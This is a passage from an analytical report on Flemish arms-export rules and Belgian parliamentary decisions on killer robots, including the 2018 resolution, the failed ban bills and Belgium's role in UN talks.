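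Political support for such duties has weakened, and the European Union has put several binding rules for companies on hold because of concerns about competitiveness. Florence Foster of the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian law and human rights, praised the report for connecting abstract international standards with the daily practice of companies and regulators. Her comment appears in the Institute's own annual report and is little evidence of how widely companies have taken up the advice.

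### The new Arms Trade Decree

In 2023 the Vlaams Vredesinstituut advised the government to get the principles of the 2012 Arms Trade Decree adopted at European level as far as possible. This would have made other countries' rules more like the Flemish ones. The government has since brought Flemish rules closer to the European minimum instead.

The Flemish government first approved a draft for a new decree on 19 December 2025, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms. In its explanatory note, *Voorontwerp van decreet tot regeling van de in-, uit-, doorvoer en overbrenging*, the government argues that the 2012 decree is complex and in places stricter than European rules, which makes it harder for companies to join international projects. The draft would make low-risk transactions easier and concentrate control on real threats. Minister-President Matthias Diependaele promised less red tape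 without weaker controls, according to Belga's *Amnesty International expresses concern over new Flemish arms trade decree*.

The Institute published unsolicited advice on the draft, according to IPIS's *Flemish government weakens controls on the arms trade* (2026). IPIS does not describe the advice's contents, but Belga calls it criticism. The detailed objections in the public debate came from others, and the Institute may not share them all. The Institute had itself asked for closer alignment with other European countries on the definition of military goods.

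The employers' organisations Voka and UNIZO welcomed the draft but complained that companies would have to supply more information about end users when importing some goods. Trade unions and Verso, the federation of social-profit employers, objected to the new exemptions from the licence requirement for European and international cooperation programmes. The Flemish Government replied that European law permits these exemptions. It added that companies using the more flexible general licences would need an internal compliance programme and would have to report every six months.

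IPIS and Amnesty International Flanders were even more critical, warning of a race to the bottom if every country applied only the European minimum. They also objected to changes in the decree's own catch-all clause for unlisted goods. Unlike the old clause, which applies automatically, the new one requires a decision in each case, so the government first has to find out about the sale. The Council of State, which reviews draft legislation, wrote that it lacked the time to check the draft against the international rules on the arms trade.

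The peace group Vredesactie feared that parts for drones and fighter jets could reach high-risk countries by way of France or Germany, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish Government approves new arms trade decree*. The Ghent module shows how this could happen. Say the drone manufacturer is German and sells its drones to an army outside Europe. If the module is still an unlisted civilian product, the firm can send it to Germany without a licence. If the firm has modified it for military use, it normally needs one, and what happens next depends on how much the Flemish Government knows and wants to know:

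- If the government knows that the drones will go to that army, it should in principle assess the risk to human rights and humanitarian law there. Under the draft it may skip this assessment when it sees no clear threat.
- If it treats the German factory as the end user, the army drops out of view. The unions and Verso said that current practice amounts to this, because officials look no further than the next industrial user.
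- If the drone is part of an international programme that includes Belgium, an exemption could remove the need for a licence altogether. IPIS warns that Flanders would then lose sight of the delivery, even afterwards.

In each case, German export control could still block the drone, but a stricter Flemish policy would no longer have much influence on the outcome. None of these rules requires an official to consider whether the drone chooses its own targets, so an export to an army with a good human rights record could pass every check even if nobody could meaningfully control the weapon.

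Strict rules do not necessarily lead to many refusals. Belga's *Flanders sees sharp rise in arms export permit requests* (2026) reports that companies applied for licences worth €776 million in 2025, up from €228 million the year before, and that the government refused none. Part of the increase came from licences that cover several years. Companies may no longer apply for exports they expect the government to reject, so the lack of refusals doesn't prove that control is lax.

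After the government gave the draft decree its final approval in May 2026, IPIS and Amnesty called on members of parliament to revise it thoroughly. According to *Reform of the Flemish Arms Trade Decree* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Flemish Parliament adopted the new decree on 15 July 2026, but it did not take effect immediately.

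## What did Belgian politicians decide on killer robots, and what part did the Institute play?

In a July 2018 resolution, the Chamber asked the federal government to make sure that the Belgian army never uses killer robots. The resolution is not legally binding. Three later bills to write a ban into the federal weapons law failed, in 2019, 2024 and 2025. The parliamentary documents show no sign that the Institute influenced any of these decisions.

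### The resolution of July 2018

The debate began in December 2016, when Hellings and De Vriendt (2016), two MPs for the Green group Ecolo-Groen, proposed a ban on researching, making, trading and using fully autonomous weapons in *relative à l'interdiction de la recherche, la production, le commerce et l'utilisation*. They feared that police forces might use such weapons against peaceful demonstrators. De Vriendt assured the defence committee that a ban would not harm civilian robotics, since more than 3,000 scientists working on civilian AI and robots had called for one.

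Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA credited the Greens with putting the subject on the agenda and asked for a hearing before his party took a position. The committee discussed the proposal at four meetings. On 4 July 2018, the governing parties (the N-VA, the Christian Democrats of CD&V and the liberals of MR and Open Vld) introduced their own text, and the committee voted 9 to 2 to work from it. Hellings complained that they could have amended his instead. According to Vandenput and Thiery, Hendrik Bogaert of CD&V explained that the committee did not agree about research and development. Buysrogge said the hearing had shown that the ban on research was the weak point of the Green proposal.

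In the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), MPs made four requests of the federal government:

- take part in the United Nations talks and work towards an internationally recognised definition of killer robots;
- campaign with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones;
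- make sure that the Belgian army never deploys killer robots in military operations;
- support robot technology for civilian purposes.

The promise about the army therefore depends on a term that states had not yet defined. It also doesn't cover armed drones, even though they are in the resolution's title, so the army could still arm a remotely piloted drone. This mattered in practice because, in February 2018, the Chamber's committee on military purchases had approved buying drones that could be armed.

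Alain Top of sp.a, the Flemish socialist party now called Vooruit, pointed out that the requests included a ban on use but not on production, research or possession. Bogaert answered that "ban" also covered production and military research and development. Buysrogge thought it obvious that a worldwide ban on use included production, and that an army forbidden to deploy a weapon could not buy it either. Hellings objected that a Belgian company or university could still develop a killer robot and sell it to anyone except the Belgian army. Richard Miller of MR replied that governments control arms exports very strictly, so the resolution would make such a sale impossible.

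Top and Hellings had the better reading of the resolution. Bogaert's explanation is evidence of what he intended, but the Chamber voted on a text about use. Miller's safeguard depended on the regional governments, which license arms exports, but the resolution is addressed only to the federal government. The majority was also divided on research. Buysrogge objected to the Greens' ban on it, while Bogaert maintained that the new text banned military research too. Miller separately proposed, in *over een actieve bijdrage van België aan de internationale onderhandelingen*, that Belgium ban the financing of production and purchases.

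On 4 July, nobody on the committee mentioned the Institute's advice on Flemish subsidies for military research, which was less than three weeks old. The advice concerned spending by the Flemish government, so federal MPs had no strong reason to read it. But six days later the Flemish innovation minister moved to open those subsidies to military projects, and the resolution would not have stopped Flanders from funding research on an autonomous weapon.

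The full Chamber adopted the resolution on 19 July by 126 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. Hellings, De Vriendt and Top abstained. De Vriendt later said that his group had not supported the text because it was a missed opportunity, but according to the Chamber's record, Meyrem Almaci, then leader of the Flemish Greens, voted in favour.

### A first bill fails

Dirk Van der Maelen and Alain Top of sp.a then proposed adding killer robots to the list of prohibited weapons in the weapons law of 8 June 2006. Unlike the resolution, their bill would have explicitly banned manufacturing and trading them. The committee rejected the bill on 6 February 2019 by 5 votes to 4, with one abstention.

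Buysrogge's party supported the principle but feared that a general ban would slow down research, and both his party and Open Vld wanted a more precise definition (Buysrogge, 2019, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*). Top offered to move one from the explanatory notes into the bill, covering weapons that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control", but the bill still failed. Buysrogge preferred an international ban because he thought a national one would have little effect. Top thought that waiting for other countries would take far too long.

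Belgian history gives Top some support. Belgium was the first country to ban anti-personnel mines and later cluster munitions, and in both cases an international treaty followed. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty on mines, so the precedent gives little reason to expect the largest armies to follow Belgium on autonomous weapons.

### Kris Verduyckt's bill

After the 2019 elections, Kris Verduyckt took over his party colleagues' bill and, in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (2019), again proposed to ban the manufacture, trade and use of killer robots. He was unhappy that Belgium had argued in Geneva for a non-binding political declaration after the Chamber had asked for a worldwide ban. His bill added the words "killer robots" to the law's list of banned weapons without defining them.

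The committee first discussed it in May 2021 and reached a vote after seven meetings over three years. In the meantime, Verduyckt and Christophe Lacroix of the French-speaking socialist party PS drafted a definition. The version adopted at first reading, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (2024), defines a fully autonomous weapon system as one that can, without human control, both select or detect a person, or a target with a person in it, and attack that person or target.

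The draft by Verduyckt and Lacroix called these weapons "lethal". A later amendment removed the word, which Verduyckt said would bring the bill into line with the latest international thinking. Removing it also widened the ban to include weapons designed to wound or blind people.

On 17 April 2024 the committee approved the definition and the ban, each by 9 votes to 4. Ponthier's report on the first reading records support from the PS, Ecolo-Groen and CD&V. Bogaert added that AI can also help people make better decisions and so prevent needless deaths, and he urged caution about prohibitions.

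Buysrogge announced that the N-VA would vote against Verduyckt's bill. He said that technology had changed a great deal since 2018 and that, to protect lives, Belgium had to invest in autonomous defences such as automatic air defence, where AI does better than people. He added that a binding ban might also hold back defensive systems, because they are often very hard to tell apart from offensive ones. Verduyckt found this contradictory. He replied that his bill concerned only offensive weapons aimed at people and did not prevent the use of new technology.

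The definition doesn't fully support him, because it does not distinguish between offence and defence. It covers any weapon that *can* attack a person, or a target with a person in it, without human control. An interceptor that can hit only missiles would remain legal. But an air defence system that could also shoot down a piloted aircraft on its own would be illegal, even if the army used it only against missiles. So would a sentry robot that guards a barracks and fires at intruders by itself. Buysrogge's worry was therefore justified for some defensive systems, though an army could keep many of them by putting a person in control. Bogaert described the bill more accurately when he distinguished weapons that target objects from weapons that target people.

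Darya Safai of the N-VA, an opposition party that had lost the votes, then requested a second reading, which obliged the committee to go through the bill again. The delay mattered because the June 2024 elections were less than two months away. The Chamber dissolved before it could vote, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'* (2025).

### The rejection of March 2025

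Staf Aerts of Groen, the Flemish Green party, resubmitted the bill after the elections with his Ecolo colleague Rajae Maouane. Their text was largely a copy of Verduyckt's, with the word "lethal" back in the title. After receiving written advice, Aerts tabled amendments to remove that word and to follow the Red Cross definition more closely. He also quoted the chief of defence, who had written that "in that sense" he favoured a ban on autonomous weapon systems. How broad a ban the general had in mind is unclear from the quotation.

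The war in Ukraine now dominated the discussion. Theo Francken of the N-VA, who became defence minister in February 2025, argued that Ukraine needed autonomous weapons to win and that Russia used them without restraint. He called a total ban on research and development completely unrealistic, pointed out that the Belgian manufacturer FN Herstal was fully engaged in this field, and thought events had overtaken the earlier hearings. Aerts asked whether Belgium would also give up its standards if Russia used chemical or biological weapons. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an enemy's behaviour should decide Belgium's own, but it is less effective against the military argument, since Belgium gave up chemical weapons together with most of the world and would be giving up autonomous weapons largely alone.

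The far-right party Vlaams Belang opposed the bill because it believed a country should not impose a ban on its own. It preferred a regulatory board for AI and a commission to check new weapons, though Belgium already had a commission for their legal review. Kjell Vander Elst of Open Vld thought the aim was noble but unachievable while Belgium's enemies cared little about ethics.

Several parties had moved since the previous spring:

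| Party | On Verduyckt's bill, April 2024 | On the Groen bill, October 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ecolo-Groen | In favour | In favour, as author |
| PS | In favour | In favour, after first asking for a more refined text |
| Vooruit | In favour, as author | Positive, but wanted a pragmatic approach and an international ban |
| CD&V | In favour, with reservations | Against such weapons, but wanted a worldwide ban instead of a national one |
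| N-VA | Against | Against |

On 26 March 2025 the committee rejected the definition, the ban and the remaining substantive article, each by 12 votes to 4. Only the opening article on the constitutional basis passed. Ponthier's report of April 2025 does not list the votes by name, but the parties other than the PS, Ecolo-Groen and the far-left PVDA-PTB, including Vooruit, had exactly 12 seats on the committee. Unless a member of those three parties voted against a ban, Vooruit must have helped to defeat what had been its own bill.

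By then Vooruit and CD&V were governing with the N-VA, MR and Les Engagés, a French-speaking centrist party. Aerts repeatedly asked the coalition parties to explain their vote, and none of them did. He told The Brussels Times that their silence was agreed and showed contempt for parliament. Coalition discipline plausibly explains Vooruit's vote, since its MP Alain Yzermans had spoken positively about the bill earlier in the debate. It may have mattered less for CD&V, whose MP Nawal Farih had already argued that a national ban would not stop other countries and would weaken Belgium.

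### Belgium at the United Nations

Belgian diplomats have taken part in the Geneva talks throughout. In 2017 they submitted a working paper on the definition of LAWS. De Vriendt told the committee in 2019 that the diplomats had reportedly ignored the resolution at a meeting in August 2018, only a month after the Chamber adopted it. In March 2019 Didier Reynders, then minister of both foreign affairs and defence, announced that Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg would propose which autonomous weapons to ban, The Brussels Times reported. That year the GGE LAWS agreed on eleven guiding principles, and Belgium contributed the one on human-machine interaction.

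The next federal government went further. In their coalition agreement of September 2020, its parties promised to take the initiative for rules on fully autonomous weapons and to pursue an international ban (quoted in Defossé, 2021, *relative à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*). Belgium chaired the GGE LAWS from April 2021 and drafted its final report for that year. Defossé, a Green MP, wanted the government to negotiate a treaty with like-minded countries if the Geneva talks failed, as states had done for mines and cluster munitions. He also asked for a national ban on research and development. Buysrogge nevertheless said in 2024 that Defossé's proposal was closer to the spirit of his own resolution than Verduyckt's bill.

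*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Schelstraete's presentation for the foreign ministry, sets out Belgium's current position. Belgium supports a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the others. It insists on meaningful human control and wants the rules to cover the development of weapons as well as their use. On this point the diplomats go further than the wording of the 2018 resolution. Since 2023 Belgium has also co-sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons.

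A party can support this diplomacy and vote against a national ban without contradicting itself, as the N-VA has done, but the outcome then depends on other states. The GGE LAWS works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. After four sessions under its 2023 mandate, the group had a draft text with broad support but no full consensus. States still disagreed on whether the result should be a binding treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. The group's mandate led up to a review conference in 2026. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by that year.

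### Why the Institute is missing from the record

In the preamble to its 2018 resolution, the Chamber referred to two of its own hearings and to texts by the UN Human Rights Council and the European Parliament, but not to any work by the Institute. Nobody mentioned the Institute when the committee discussed the 2019 bill. In May 2021 fifteen organisations urged the foreign minister to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They included the research group GRIP, Pax Christi Vlaanderen and Vredesactie, but not the Institute. Its absence is understandable, because most of the signatories campaign for a cause, while the Institute takes positions through its politically mixed board.

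The committee handling the Groen bill evidently knew the Institute and valued its advice on defence, but turned to others for advice on autonomous weapons. The president of the Chamber asked the Belgian Council of State for an opinion on 17 October 2024, the day after the committee's first meeting on the bill. The other advisers included the International Red Cross and the French Institute of International Relations. In January 2025, while the bill was still pending, the Flemish Peace Institute published the two notes that the same committee had requested on other subjects, one of them defence innovation.

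The most likely reason is that the Institute had no research of its own on the subject. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, had published six reports on it by 2021, and the Red Cross had its own definition and proposals for a treaty.

The Institute may have had some influence that left no written record. Duquet and Schelstraete were both on the first day's programme at the 2022 colloquium in Brussels, and MPs may have read the Institute's work on exports or dual-use technology without citing it. Flemish politicians may also have used that work in their own debates, which the federal documents would not show.
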